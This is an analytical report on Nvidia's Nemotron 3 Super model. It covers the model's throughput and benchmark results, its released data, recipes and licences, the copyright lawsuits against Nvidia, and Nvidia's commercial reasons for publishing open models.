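### Why the speed advantage ranges from 11% to 7.5 times

Nvidia's best-known speed claim is that Super has up to 2.2 times the throughput of gpt-oss and 7.5 times that of Qwen3.5. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, and the models ran on B200 chips. Nvidia tried two serving programs, vLLM and its own TensorRT-LLM, and used whichever was faster for each model.

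Super ran in 4-bit NVFP4 and gpt-oss in its own 4-bit format, but Qwen3.5 ran at 16 bits. Raschka points out in *Nemotron 3 Super Throughput Notes* that the 7.5 figure therefore combines the effects of the design, the number format and the software. Nvidia's chart also includes Super at 16 bits.

| Model and format | Throughput relative to gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Super, 4-bit | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss, 4-bit | 1.0 |
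| Super, 16-bit | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 16-bit | 0.3 |

When both models run at 16 bits, Super is only about twice as fast as Qwen3.5. The rest of Super's 7.5-fold speed advantage comes from running it in the smaller format, which made it nearly four times as fast. Compressing Qwen3.5 as well would close some of the gap.

Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports an independent test, also on B200s, but with 50,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, as when an agent reads a lot of code and makes a small change. The firm had access to the model before launch. Super's throughput was 11% higher than gpt-oss's and about 1.7 times Qwen3.5's, though Qwen3.5 again ran at 16 bits and Super at 4.

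The mix of input and output probably explains much of the difference. Input made up 96% of the tokens in this test and 11% in Nvidia's. Arithmetic usually limits how fast a chip reads input, and gpt-oss needs less arithmetic than Super. The speed of writing output depends more on fetching data from memory, and Super's small attention cache reduces how much data the chip must fetch. By the end of a 72,000-token text, the cache takes up about 0.4 gigabytes per conversation, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for gpt-oss.

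Artificial Analysis fixed the number of users at eight per chip, so Super could not use its smaller cache to serve more people at once. The firm also turned off multi-token drafting and did little tuning for individual models, to keep the comparison like for like. Its 11% is therefore a conservative figure for Super, while Nvidia's 2.2 comes from conditions that suit the model well. Raschka adds that short chats, or serving software without good support for Super's unusual layers, could change the models' ranking. He recommends that developers test with their own prompt and output lengths.

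At launch, Nvidia also claimed that Nemotron 3 Super had more than five times the throughput of the previous Nemotron Super. That 49-billion-parameter model, from 2025, was dense, so it used nearly four times as many parameters for each token as the new one. This difference probably accounts for a large part of the gain.

### The Artificial Analysis index and the cost of long answers

Artificial Analysis gave Super 36 on its Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests. The score is sometimes reported as 37, but the firm published 36 at launch and 36.0 in June. Gpt-oss scored 33 and Qwen3.5 scored 42, which fits the pattern in Nvidia's own scores. On the hard part of Terminal Bench, the firm measured 29% for Super, one or two tasks more than Nvidia's 25.8%.

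The firm used the 16-bit version of Super to measure intelligence and the 4-bit version to measure throughput. It relied on Nvidia's own comparison of the two versions for the claim that one model offers both.

Super wrote 110 million tokens to complete the index, about 40% more than gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting and 20% fewer than Nano. Two much stronger closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote 160 million and 120 million at their highest settings.

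The extra tokens cancel part of Super's speed advantage over gpt-oss. If Super needs 1.4 times as many tokens for a task, its throughput has to be 1.4 times as high to finish in the same time. With Nvidia's throughput ratio of 2.2, a chip running Super would still complete about 1.6 times as many tasks. With the 1.11 from the independent test, it could complete fewer than with gpt-oss. The 1.4 is an average over one set of tests, so the result will vary by task, but tokens per second alone will usually overstate Super's advantage.

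### Speed and price from hosting companies

Most developers rent access to a model this large, and its speed depends on the host's chips and how many customers share them. Artificial Analysis measured up to 484 tokens per second from Super's first hosts, with 10,000 tokens of input. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports about 442 tokens per second for Super, 278 for gpt-oss at high reasoning effort and 266 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

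Users still had to wait for an answer, because Super reasons first. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' continually updated page *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B* put the typical wait for the first word at 8.6 seconds, compared with a median of 4.5 seconds for open models of similar size.

The same page gives median prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens across the three hosts that still offered the model. At these prices, the output tokens for the whole index would cost $99. Similar-sized open models had median prices of $0.30 and $0.81, so Super was not especially cheap by then. Some hosts have charged much less. Design for Online's *NVIDIA*, a listing of models and prices, gives $0.09 per million input tokens.

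Nvidia's efficiency gains evidently don't translate directly into lower prices for customers. Hosts set prices according to competition and demand as well as costs, and a host with few customers for a model can't keep its chips busy.

### PinchBench

In its launch post, Nvidia also said Super scored 85.6% on PinchBench, making it the best open model in its class. PinchBench tests models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use as a personal assistant. Nvidia's Jensen Huang presented the results at the company's GTC conference.

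The first version of the test had 23 tasks. According to Kilo's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*, these included creating a calendar event, researching a share price, sorting emails by urgency and remembering a fact between sessions. Scripts graded some tasks, Claude Opus graded others, and both graded the rest. Kilo, the company behind the test, sells a hosted version of OpenClaw and was offering Super free when it published the results.

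Kilo explained that the 85.6% was the best of Super's three runs, and that the average was 84.7%. Super's ranking depends on which score is used, according to figures from OpenClaw Report, a site that covers the program.

| Model | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 85.6% | 84.7% |

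Nemotron 3 Super had a higher average score than the leading closed models, but its best run did not beat theirs. The best runs were effectively level, since the whole range from Super to Sonnet was less than a third of the 4.3 points each task is worth.

The average lead of about 4 points is more interesting, and OpenClaw Report attributes it to consistency. Super got full marks in all three runs for setting up a project's folders, creating a calendar event and researching a share price, and nearly full marks for summarising spreadsheets. It did badly when something went wrong. When asked to generate an image, it got an error from one service and spent the rest of its budget looking through OpenClaw's add-ons. It averaged 27% on that task, though Opus scored zero.

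PinchBench is weak evidence that Super is steady on routine work, a valuable trait in an agent. Super had led Opus and GPT-5.4, but its average fell to 79.4%, below both of theirs, when Kilo connected it through a proxy that forced limits on its reasoning. Super's lead also rests on only three runs of a short test.

Kilo later acknowledged serious faults in the first version. Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* explains that the leaderboard averaged only the tasks a model had completed, so a model that did one easy task could outrank one that did all 23. One task was nearly impossible. The grader sometimes started before the record of a run was complete, which produced wrong scores without any warning. The second version has 148 tasks and reports how much the scores vary. Super's launch result is good evidence that it could handle simple office tasks about as well as much stronger models, but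 not that it was a better agent.

### Harder tasks, and the lack of safety results

Super scored much lower on harder office work. EnterpriseOps-Gym has 1,150 tasks in which an agent must work across several business systems, with 512 tools in all. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Nemotron 3 Super Tops The Open-Source AI Model Chart* reports that Super came first among open models, but with a score of only 27.3. A company that chose Super for its 85.6% on PinchBench could be badly disappointed by its performance on jobs like these.

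None of the tests above measures safety, and Nvidia's technical report doesn't provide that information either. A developer would need to test how well Super resists harmful requests and prompt injection before letting it read someone's email or run commands.

### How quickly other models overtook Super

Super never led open models of its size on the Artificial Analysis index, since Qwen3.5-122B was already ahead on the day of release. By June, Google's Gemma 4 31B, with a quarter of Super's parameters, had also passed it. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) lists scores of 39.2 for Gemma 4 31B and 53.9 for Moonshot's much larger Kimi K2.6.

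The firm then moved to a harder version of the index, which lowered every score. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Super a score of 26 in August. The table combines that report with Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 122B A10B vs NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B*. Both list Nano at 15, so they almost certainly use the same version of the index.

| Model | Index in March 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
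| Qwen3.5-122B | 42 | 33 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 36 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 24 | 15 |
| Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | – | 35 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | – | 32 |

Super's score fell from 36 to 26 because the scale changed, and its position among the older models hardly moved. It looks weak because newer models scored higher. Five months after Super's release, developers could get better results from a smaller model. Qwen3.6 scored 6 points more with less than a third of Super's total parameters and about a quarter of its active ones.

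*Nemotron-3-Super-120B*, from the hosting company Doubleword, also lists the model as retired and recommends Muse Glimmer as a replacement. By December, Artificial Analysis had marked Super as deprecated and was testing it less often and directing readers to the model's successor from Nvidia.

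## March 2026: the data, recipes and licence Nvidia released

Qwen3.5-122B did better than Super in most tests, and anyone could download either model. Super's advantage was that Nvidia also published much of the material used to make it.

| What Nvidia published | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| The finished model, in 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions | Run it or fine-tune it |
| The base model, before post-training | Give it different post-training |
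| The judge from reinforcement learning | Score answers when training another model |
| Pretraining datasets | Train another model on the same text |
| Post-training examples | Teach another model similar skills |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Train or test other agents on the same tasks |
| Training code and recipes | Repeat or change individual steps |
| Evaluation settings | Rerun Nvidia's tests |

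The downloadable files hold 123.6 billion parameters, according to Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the Nemotron family, which is 3 billion more than the count in the technical report. The difference is about the size of one expert layer, so the extra parameters are probably the multi-token prediction layers.

Nvidia said the post-training collection had about 40 million samples at launch and about 50 million by August. Super's fine-tuning used about 7 million, so much of the collection must come from work on other models. The collection is also an incomplete record of Super's training, since Nvidia says on the model card that it contains "major portions" of the fine-tuning data. Daily.dev counted 15 reinforcement-learning environments released with Super, while Nvidia had trained the model in 21 configurations.

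### How much of the training data is public

In its December white paper, Nvidia promised to release "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". The model card lists these pretraining collections.

| Collection | Tokens (trillions) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC v2 and v2.1 | 9.13 | Web pages, including rewritten and translated ones |
| Nemotron-Pretraining-Code v1 and v2 | 1.09 | Code from GitHub and synthetic code |
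| Nemotron-CC-Code | 0.43 | Web pages containing code |
| Nemotron-Pretraining-Specialized | 0.34 | Synthetic science, reasoning and coding texts |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 0.13 | Web pages containing maths |
| Total | 11.1 | |

The synthetic datasets Nvidia made specifically for Super add only 9 billion tokens to this total, which is consistent with Nvidia's rounded figure of over 10 trillion.

The model card also gives a larger total of 15.6 trillion tokens in 153 datasets. This appears to cover all the data Nvidia documents, including data it did not release. On these figures, Nvidia published about 71% of the documented tokens, though the true share could differ somewhat because successive versions of a collection may overlap. Some of the rest is available elsewhere, such as FinePDFs, a public collection of PDF documents.

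Nvidia trained Super on 25 trillion tokens, 9.4 trillion more than the model card lists. Repeated use of the same text explains the difference better than undisclosed data does. Maths made up 6.4% of the mixture, or 1.6 trillion tokens. The two datasets that seem to have supplied most of it hold about 0.2 trillion, so Super must have gone through them roughly eight times. The same calculation gives nearly three passes through the code and about 1.3 through the web pages.

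Nvidia withheld some data that belongs to other companies, including a translation archive from TAUS and coding problems from HackerRank. It also withheld some of its own, including software-engineering tasks and long texts for reinforcement learning. These sets are probably small compared with the web data, but they could matter a lot for Super's skills as an agent. Nvidia's promise covered only data it has the right to redistribute, but that limit doesn't explain every omission. The private data includes simple Sudoku and Minesweeper puzzles, and it is hard to see who else would hold rights to those.

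"Public" also needs qualifying. About 97% of the released pretraining tokens are in collections that require Nvidia's approval and come with a contract. On the download page for one such collection, Nvidia's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, users must confirm that they will use the data only to train models. The contract, which Nvidia (2025) calls the Data Agreement for Model Training, has these main terms:

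- Users may not pass the data on to anyone else.
- Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the user has 14 days to delete the data.
- Nvidia grants no rights in copyrighted material that the data may contain, and users are responsible for making sure their use of it is legal.
- Users own the models they train on the data, and they keep that ownership if the agreement ends.

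This is enough for a company that wants to train a model and keep it, but not for an archive or a group of universities that wants to share a corrected copy. Nvidia released most of the post-training data, around 50 datasets, under a much less restrictive Creative Commons licence that permits sharing and commercial use with attribution.

### From a web page to training text

Most of the web data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Nvidia used its English pages from 2013 to early 2025, removed duplicates, and sorted the rest by quality. It then had models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B rewrite many of the better pages. For 15 other languages, Nvidia had no reliable program for judging quality, so it filtered pages with simple rules. From GitHub, it kept only code under licences it had listed as permissive.

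Pages containing code need special care. Suppose a tutorial shows how to add up a list of prices in Python.

1. **Archive.** Common Crawl saves the page's HTML, in which the tutorial is mixed up with menus, adverts and layout instructions.
2. **Render.** Lynx, a text-only browser, turns the HTML into plain text laid out as it would appear on a screen. The line "total += price" stays indented under "for price in prices:". Without the indentation, the program would not run.
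3. **Clean.** Microsoft's phi-4 model tidies the text, for example by dropping a leftover menu such as "Home, Log in, Subscribe".
4. **Train.** The explanation and the working code go into Nemotron-CC-Code as one document.

Nvidia used phi-4 on web pages with maths too, and kept their formulas in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting equations.

Nvidia made some of the synthetic data from exam questions instead. It used a Qwen3 model to write new multiple-choice questions similar to existing ones, and DeepSeek-V3 to answer each of them several times. It kept only answers that agreed with the majority. This produced about 3.5 million samples, but majority voting can't filter out a mistake that DeepSeek-V3 makes consistently.

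To test these questions, Nvidia trained a late version of Nano on another 100 billion tokens, 1% of which came from the new set. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, the MMLU score rose from 77.22 to 77.51 and the AIME score from 53.3 to 56.7. The AIME gain is a single problem out of 30, so these results are weak evidence that the data helped.

Nvidia used a different check for the coding problems based on HumanEval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote about 23 million solutions, and Nvidia discarded those that weren't valid Python or that used extra software libraries. Nvidia doesn't report running the programs, so functions that returned the wrong answer could have stayed in the dataset.

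### Whether anyone could repeat the run

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as running the model. For Super's pretraining, that gives

6 × 12.7 billion × 25 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

By the same formula, DeepSeek-V3 needed about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took 2.788 million chip-hours. At that rate, Super's pretraining would take about 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $3.2 million at $2 an hour and last about 33 days on a cluster the size of DeepSeek's.

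The full cost would be higher, as with DeepSeek's own figures. Training may also use the chips less efficiently because Super's experts are small, though newer chips with 4-bit arithmetic would save time. A well-funded startup or national laboratory could afford to repeat the run, but most university groups could not.

Even with enough chips, researchers could produce only a similar model. They would lack the private datasets and some of the reinforcement-learning environments. Nvidia's model card describes part of the GitHub collection as "code references", which suggests that users must fetch the files themselves, and some will have changed or disappeared since Nvidia collected them. The release also appears to lack checkpoints from the middle of training, which Ai2 publishes for its models. Without them, researchers can't compare a repeat run with the original at, say, 5 trillion tokens.

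Outsiders can rerun many of Nvidia's tests with its published settings. The main exceptions at release were several agent tests that Nvidia's public tools did not yet cover. These tests were among the most relevant to Super's purpose. For SWE-Bench and BrowseComp, Nvidia had used other programs, including internal ones that it planned to publish later.

Reusing parts of the release is much easier than reproducing it. Jupiter-N, the Welsh and British adaptation of Super, didn't have to be pretrained from scratch. A research group could also test a new dataset on Nano, as Nvidia did with its exam questions. Training Nano on 100 billion tokens takes about a thousandth of the computing used to pretrain Super, and costs roughly $3,000 at the same prices.

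### Comparison with Olmo, gpt-oss and Qwen

Artificial Analysis's Openness Index scores models from 0 to 100 for access to the model and information about its training. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Super 83, behind only models from Ai2 and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. It called Super by far the most intelligent model with that level of openness.

Artificial Analysis now lists a successor, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with the same score. The table compares it with Ai2's Olmo 3 and with Nvidia's Nano 2 from 2025, whose points come from the index's specification. Some of the successor's entries are calculated from its subtotals.

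| Component (3 points each) | Olmo 3 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nemotron Nano 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for the weights | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Access to the training data | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Licence for the training data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Description of the method | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training code | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Index score | 89 | 83 | 67 |

Nvidia's later model scores one point lower than Olmo because of its lower score for access to data. The index probably understates the gap. Its scale for data licences is based mainly on commercial use and attribution, so Nvidia's contract, which bans sharing and has a 30-day notice clause, gets the same score as Olmo's licence.

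Gpt-oss-120b gets full marks for its weights and their licence but none for its data. Artificial Analysis (2025) described OpenAI's disclosure about the gpt-oss models as minimal apart from the weights. The Qwen3 family gets one point out of three for describing its method, because Alibaba disclosed little beyond the architecture. Super is much closer to Olmo than to either of them. Its additional disclosure matters to developers who want to build another model, but is of little use to those who only want to run one.

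### The licences for the model

Super came out under the Nvidia Open Model License, VentureBeat reported. This was the permissive licence of Nemotron-4 340B, updated in October 2025. In the updated text, Nvidia (2025) sets out three ways in which a user could lose the right to use the model:

- **Removing guardrails.** The user's rights end automatically if they disable or weaken a safety guardrail without adding a substantially similar one. A researcher who fine-tuned Super to stop refusing questions about malware would probably have lost the licence.
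- **Suing over the model.** The licence ends if the user sues anyone on the grounds that the model infringes a copyright or patent.
- **Rejecting new terms.** Nvidia can change the licence to meet legal requirements, and users must accept the changes or stop using the model.

Nvidia later moved Super to its Nemotron Open Model License, dated December 2025. The Reddit user JockY, in *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, welcomed the end of the "rug-pull clauses". The new licence is irrevocable and omits the guardrail clause (Nvidia, 2025). The model card still advises users to replace any guardrail they remove, but the licence no longer requires it.

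The new licence keeps the litigation clause and extends it to lawsuits over the model's output. Both licences refer to lawsuits against "any entity". A newspaper that used Super would therefore lose its licence if it sued a hosting company because Super had reproduced its articles. An AI-written summary in the Reddit post wrongly limits the clause to lawsuits against Nvidia, and *Open-Source Speed Demon* makes the same mistake about the original clause.

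On 28 May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a standard licence for AI models, and announced that Nvidia would adopt it for future Nemotron releases. Arcee AI, which also adopted it, says users can modify its models, train other models on their output and sell products based on them, in any field.

Nvidia's pages are inconsistent about whether the licence change applies to Super. Its open-source page lists all of Nemotron 3 under OpenMDW-1.1, while its fact sheet lists Nano and Super as still under the earlier licence. The fact sheet is more likely to be right, because it treats each model separately and matches Super's model card.

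According to the fact sheet, Super's download page links to the licence on Nvidia's website but doesn't include the text. Nvidia could change that text without leaving a record in the model's files, so a cautious company would keep its own copy. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, has approved neither licence, although Nvidia's product page calls Nemotron "truly open source".

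### Copyright claims

Abdi Nazemian and other authors sued Nvidia in March 2024, alleging that it trained models on pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that Jon Tigar, a federal judge in California, let their main claims proceed in May 2026. Those claims concern an older model, Megatron 345M, and other models that the authors have not identified.

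The case concerns Nvidia's code as well as its data. The authors object to scripts in Nvidia's NeMo toolkit and link them to The Pile, a dataset that included a large collection of pirated books. They allege that the scripts have "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement", according to the judge's summary quoted by Tom's Hardware. If the authors win on this point, publishing a complete recipe could be risky for Nvidia even if it doesn't release the data.

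So far the case has revealed little about Super. The two sides had agreed to limit the evidence to material from before July 2024, according to PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026), though the authors are challenging how the court has enforced that date. Super's catalogue of datasets doesn't name The Pile or its pirated books, and the book collections it does name are mainly old or openly licensed works. Many of the web pages in Super's data, however, are bound to be under copyright.

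The authors expanded their case in November. They now allege that Nvidia uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them, according to *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (Slashdot, 2026). *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has argued that training on books is fair use, a defence under US copyright law. That defence would not necessarily cover giving copies to others, which releasing a training dataset also involves.

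Documenting training data also carries a legal risk. The music company Jamendo is suing Nvidia over two audio models, and it cites Nvidia's own research papers as evidence of what the models were trained on, according to PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026). A developer that published nothing about its data would be harder to sue in this way, so such lawsuits, whatever their merits, give companies a reason to disclose less.

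### Recall and inspection

The main safety argument against releasing weights is that the developer can't take them back. A company that sells access to a model can block accounts or withdraw the model if it learns that criminals are using it. Nvidia could publish a safer version of Super, but existing copies would keep working. Nvidia's original guardrail clause offered some legal protection but was unlikely to deter someone already breaking the law. Artificial Analysis accepts safety as a possible reason for sharing less and does not treat a higher openness score as always better.

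The reply is that outsiders can inspect an open model and find problems that its developer missed or kept quiet about. Nvidia argues on its open-source page that a model nobody can reproduce is "just a licensed black box", and invites users to verify its results. The argument is a good one when applied to Super's weights, because anyone can test them for harmful behaviour. Such testing is especially useful because Nvidia's technical report has no safety scores.

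The argument is weaker for the pretraining data. Nvidia's contract permits users only to train on the data, and it forbids them from publishing evaluations or test results about the datasets without written consent. A researcher who searched the web data for instructions on making weapons and reported the findings would probably breach the contract. Nvidia could fix this by adding an exception for research, and would apparently lose little by doing so.

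Inspection also can't repair copies people have already downloaded, so it only partly answers the concern about recall. For Super, the added risk was probably small, because people who wanted to misuse an open model could already download the stronger Qwen3.5-122B. Nvidia could not make that argument about a model well ahead of every other open one.

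## March to November 2026: why Nvidia builds models that compete with its customers

Super and the data and recipes released with it help other companies build models. Some of Nvidia's most important customers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on selling access to their own models. A business that downloads Nemotron may have less reason to pay them.

### The reasons Nvidia gives

In March 2026 two Nvidia vice presidents, Bryan Catanzaro and Kari Briski, said the company builds models to learn what its future chips will need, to test whole data centres, and to help the wider community of AI developers grow.

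Super's development supports the first reason, since Nvidia ran into trouble with 4-bit training and with rounding the Mamba-2 state. A chip takes years to design, so it helps to find such problems before customers do. The second reason is also plausible, because a long training run strains networks and storage in ways a single-chip test can't reproduce.

But these two reasons explain only why Nvidia trains models. It could learn just as much from a model it kept to itself, so the case for giving models away must depend on the third reason.

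In the *Business* chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia says it sped up its releases of Nemotron and Cosmos "in support of market development", and that companies, governments and startups can use open models to build applications that run on its platform. Jensen Huang had similarly told investors in August 2025 that open models were bringing large companies, software firms and robotics companies into AI, because these businesses wanted to build their own custom software, according to CIO Dive.

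### How a free model can sell chips

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other. A model needs chips to run, so a chip maker can gain from cheap models even if it earns nothing from the models themselves.

Suppose an AI service costs businesses $10 per thousand conversations, of which $4 pays for Nvidia chips and $6 goes to the model's developer. If businesses spend $1,000, they get 100,000 conversations and Nvidia gets $400. Then a free model of the same quality appears, and the price falls to $4. If businesses still spend $1,000, they get 250,000 conversations and Nvidia gets the full $1,000, an increase of $600.

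The result depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| After the free model appears | Nvidia's sales before | Nvidia's sales after |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses keep spending $1,000 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Businesses want no more conversations than before | $400 | $400 |
| Businesses keep spending $1,000, but 70% of it goes on rival chips | $400 | $300 |
| Businesses keep spending $1,000, but the developer had spent its whole $6 on Nvidia chips | $1,000 | $1,000 |

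The last case is the most awkward for Nvidia, because AI laboratories use much of their income to buy or rent chips for training, and OpenAI spends more than it earns. Some of the revenue that OpenAI loses to a free model would have gone to Nvidia anyway. The argument works best for customers who would never have paid for a closed model, such as a hospital that can't send its records to another company.

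Nvidia's open models could pay for themselves with a small increase in its sales. Its gross margin was 71.1% in fiscal 2026, so it kept about 71 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the products. Even if Nvidia spent the whole $26 billion of cloud commitments on open models, at $5.2 billion a year, about $7.3 billion of extra annual sales would cover it, or 3.4% of its fiscal 2026 revenue. It is impossible to tell from the accounts whether Nemotron has brought in that much.

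Nvidia can also gain from having more buyers. If a handful of closed laboratories did nearly all the world's AI work, they could bargain hard over prices or move to their own chips. The description of a CNBC television interview, *Clément Delangue on what Nvidia's open-source power grab really means* (2026), compares Huang with Mark Zuckerberg, who spent years trying to escape Meta's dependence on Apple's and Google's platforms. By this account, Huang is making sure Nvidia never ends up in the same position. Tunguz quotes Huang as saying that a single laboratory had driven demand a year earlier, but that several now did, along with "a thriving open-model ecosystem". In the same period, specialist cloud companies accounted for most of the growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the first time. Open models probably contributed to this, since small cloud companies can host them without anyone's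 permission, but Huang also credited new laboratories and robotics.

Nvidia's political positions fit the argument that it gains from any popular model run on its chips better than its marketing does. If its main aim were to win users for Nemotron, a ban on Chinese models would help, because Qwen and Kimi are Nemotron's strongest open rivals. But Huang argued against a ban in an interview with Axios in July 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Three days later he shared an open letter on open-weight models signed by 25 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. Nvidia has also warned that government limits on open-source AI and Chinese models are a risk to its business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Huang has another motive for opposing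 a ban, since he would like to sell more chips in China, but his opposition is still consistent with the argument.

Wanting cheap models doesn't explain why Nvidia is spending money to build its own. Alibaba and DeepSeek already give away good models at no cost to Nvidia, and Qwen3.5-122B was better than Super in most tests.

### Models tuned for other companies' chips

The likely answer is in Nvidia's annual report. After noting the rise of good open models, Nvidia warns that open-source AI depends on adoption by developers and that, "if deployed on our competitors' platforms, it could reduce demand" for its products (third row of the table). PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Huang Bets Full Stack Beats Open Source* had described the same risk, that popular models optimised for rival hardware could weaken Nvidia's hold on developers.

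A model can cause this problem even if it runs on Nvidia's chips. Its developer chooses number formats, layer sizes and a way of dividing the work between chips, and these choices suit some hardware better than others. Super's 4-bit format, for example, suits Blackwell. If the most popular open models were designed to suit another company's chips, buyers would have a reason to switch. By publishing good models of its own, with the data and recipes, Nvidia can influence the designs that other developers copy.

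DeepSeek was the most obvious candidate for such a shift. In March 2026, people in the industry expected it to release a model built for chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. In April, DeepSeek released V4, which could run on both Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's. This is less harmful to Nvidia than a model that runs well only on Huawei's chips, but it removes one reason for a Chinese buyer to prefer Nvidia.

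Nvidia had little business left to lose in China by then. It made only about $60 million there from the H20 chips that the US government licensed for sale after August 2025. When it wrote its annual report, it had sold none of the more powerful H200s under a later licence and didn't know whether China would let them in. In a summary of Nvidia's accounts for July 2026, the financial software company Hudson Labs describes it as effectively shut out of the Chinese data-centre market. Export rules caused most of this loss, and Huawei-compatible models only made it easier for Chinese companies to fill the gap.

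The bigger risk for Nvidia is outside China. Chinese open models are popular worldwide, and most people in other countries now run them on Nvidia's hardware. If Chinese developers started designing mainly for Huawei's chips because Huawei was the only supplier they could count on, their models might gradually run less well on Nvidia's. This hasn't happened yet, since V4 supports both companies' chips. But the risk gives Nvidia a commercial reason to want a strong American open model, whoever makes it.

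### Customers, investments and guarantees

Nvidia depends on a few large buyers. In fiscal 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% of its revenue and another for 14%. In the first half of fiscal 2027, three customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%, according to Hudson Labs' summary.

These figures don't show how much Nvidia relies on AI laboratories. Its direct customers include companies that assemble servers for others, and it doesn't name the customers whose percentages it reports. Laboratories also often rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. Nvidia says in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue through cloud companies. That company is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself with the same phrase.

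In November 2025, Nvidia announced that OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and that Anthropic would use Nvidia hardware for the first time, starting with 1 gigawatt. The size of AI data centres is usually measured in power, and 10 gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

Nvidia also owns stakes in some of its customers. In fiscal 2026 it invested $17.5 billion in infrastructure funds and private companies, including AI model developers that buy its products. It announced an investment in Anthropic as part of a technical partnership, and said in its annual report that it was still finalising one in OpenAI. By October it held stakes in both, according to the Chinese news article *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* by 鲍. Nvidia's investments in private companies grew from $22.3 billion in January 2026 to $99 billion in July.

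Nvidia made the largest commitment in August 2026, when it agreed to guarantee the leases on data centres that SB Energy is providing for OpenAI. If the rent goes unpaid, Nvidia could have to pay up to $105 billion over 20 years, four times the $26 billion for open models, although the maximum falls as the payments are made.

Nvidia therefore benefits when open models bring new users to AI, but it would suffer if they took so much business from OpenAI that OpenAI couldn't pay its rent. A developer who is counting on Nvidia for an open model as good as the best closed ones has some reason to worry, because Nvidia has more money at stake in the closed laboratories than in Nemotron. We can't tell from Super how Nvidia would handle this conflict, because Super was well behind the best closed models and was never likely to take their most valuable customers.

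Nvidia has spread its risk by also paying for stakes in, and agreements with, companies that make open models. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* reports a $6 billion agreement in August with Poolside, one such developer. In October Nvidia was in talks about buying another, Reflection AI, or investing more in it. If customers move from closed models to open ones, Nvidia loses on some investments, gains on others and still sells chips.

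### How customers have responded

Amazon doesn't seem much bothered by Nemotron. On an earnings call in August, Nvidia (2026) said that Amazon's cloud division would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028 and would offer the Nemotron models to its own customers. A cloud company earns money by renting out computers, whichever model runs on them, so it has no strong reason to object. OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose, but both kept expanding their use of Nvidia's chips as Nvidia released more models.

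Several large customers make their own chips. Google has TPUs, Amazon has Trainium and Meta has MTIA, and Tunguz asks whether these will eventually slow their purchases from Nvidia. Nemotron did not prompt these projects, since all three companies had begun before Nvidia released its first Nemotron model in November 2023, and Nvidia's 71% margin is reason enough to look for an alternative. Competition over models might make them more determined, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of Nvidia's prices.

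Customers could be unhappy about Nvidia's models without saying so. In 2024, employees of some of Nvidia's customers said they feared it would charge them more or sell them less if they also bought chips from rivals such as AMD, according to Capital Brief. Their complaint wasn't about models, but a company with such fears would probably hesitate to criticise Nvidia in public about anything else.

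### Whether open models lock users in

Critics see Nvidia's free models as a way to draw customers to its hardware. Fortune (2026) wrote that a strong open-source ecosystem gives customers more choice outside the closed laboratories and "keeps more of the market tied to Nvidia's hardware". CNBC describes the strategy as giving away software and making money from the hardware it runs on. Nvidia is fairly open about this, and quotes the consultancy Bain as saying that "open ecosystems drive hardware adoption" in a document about its March conference.

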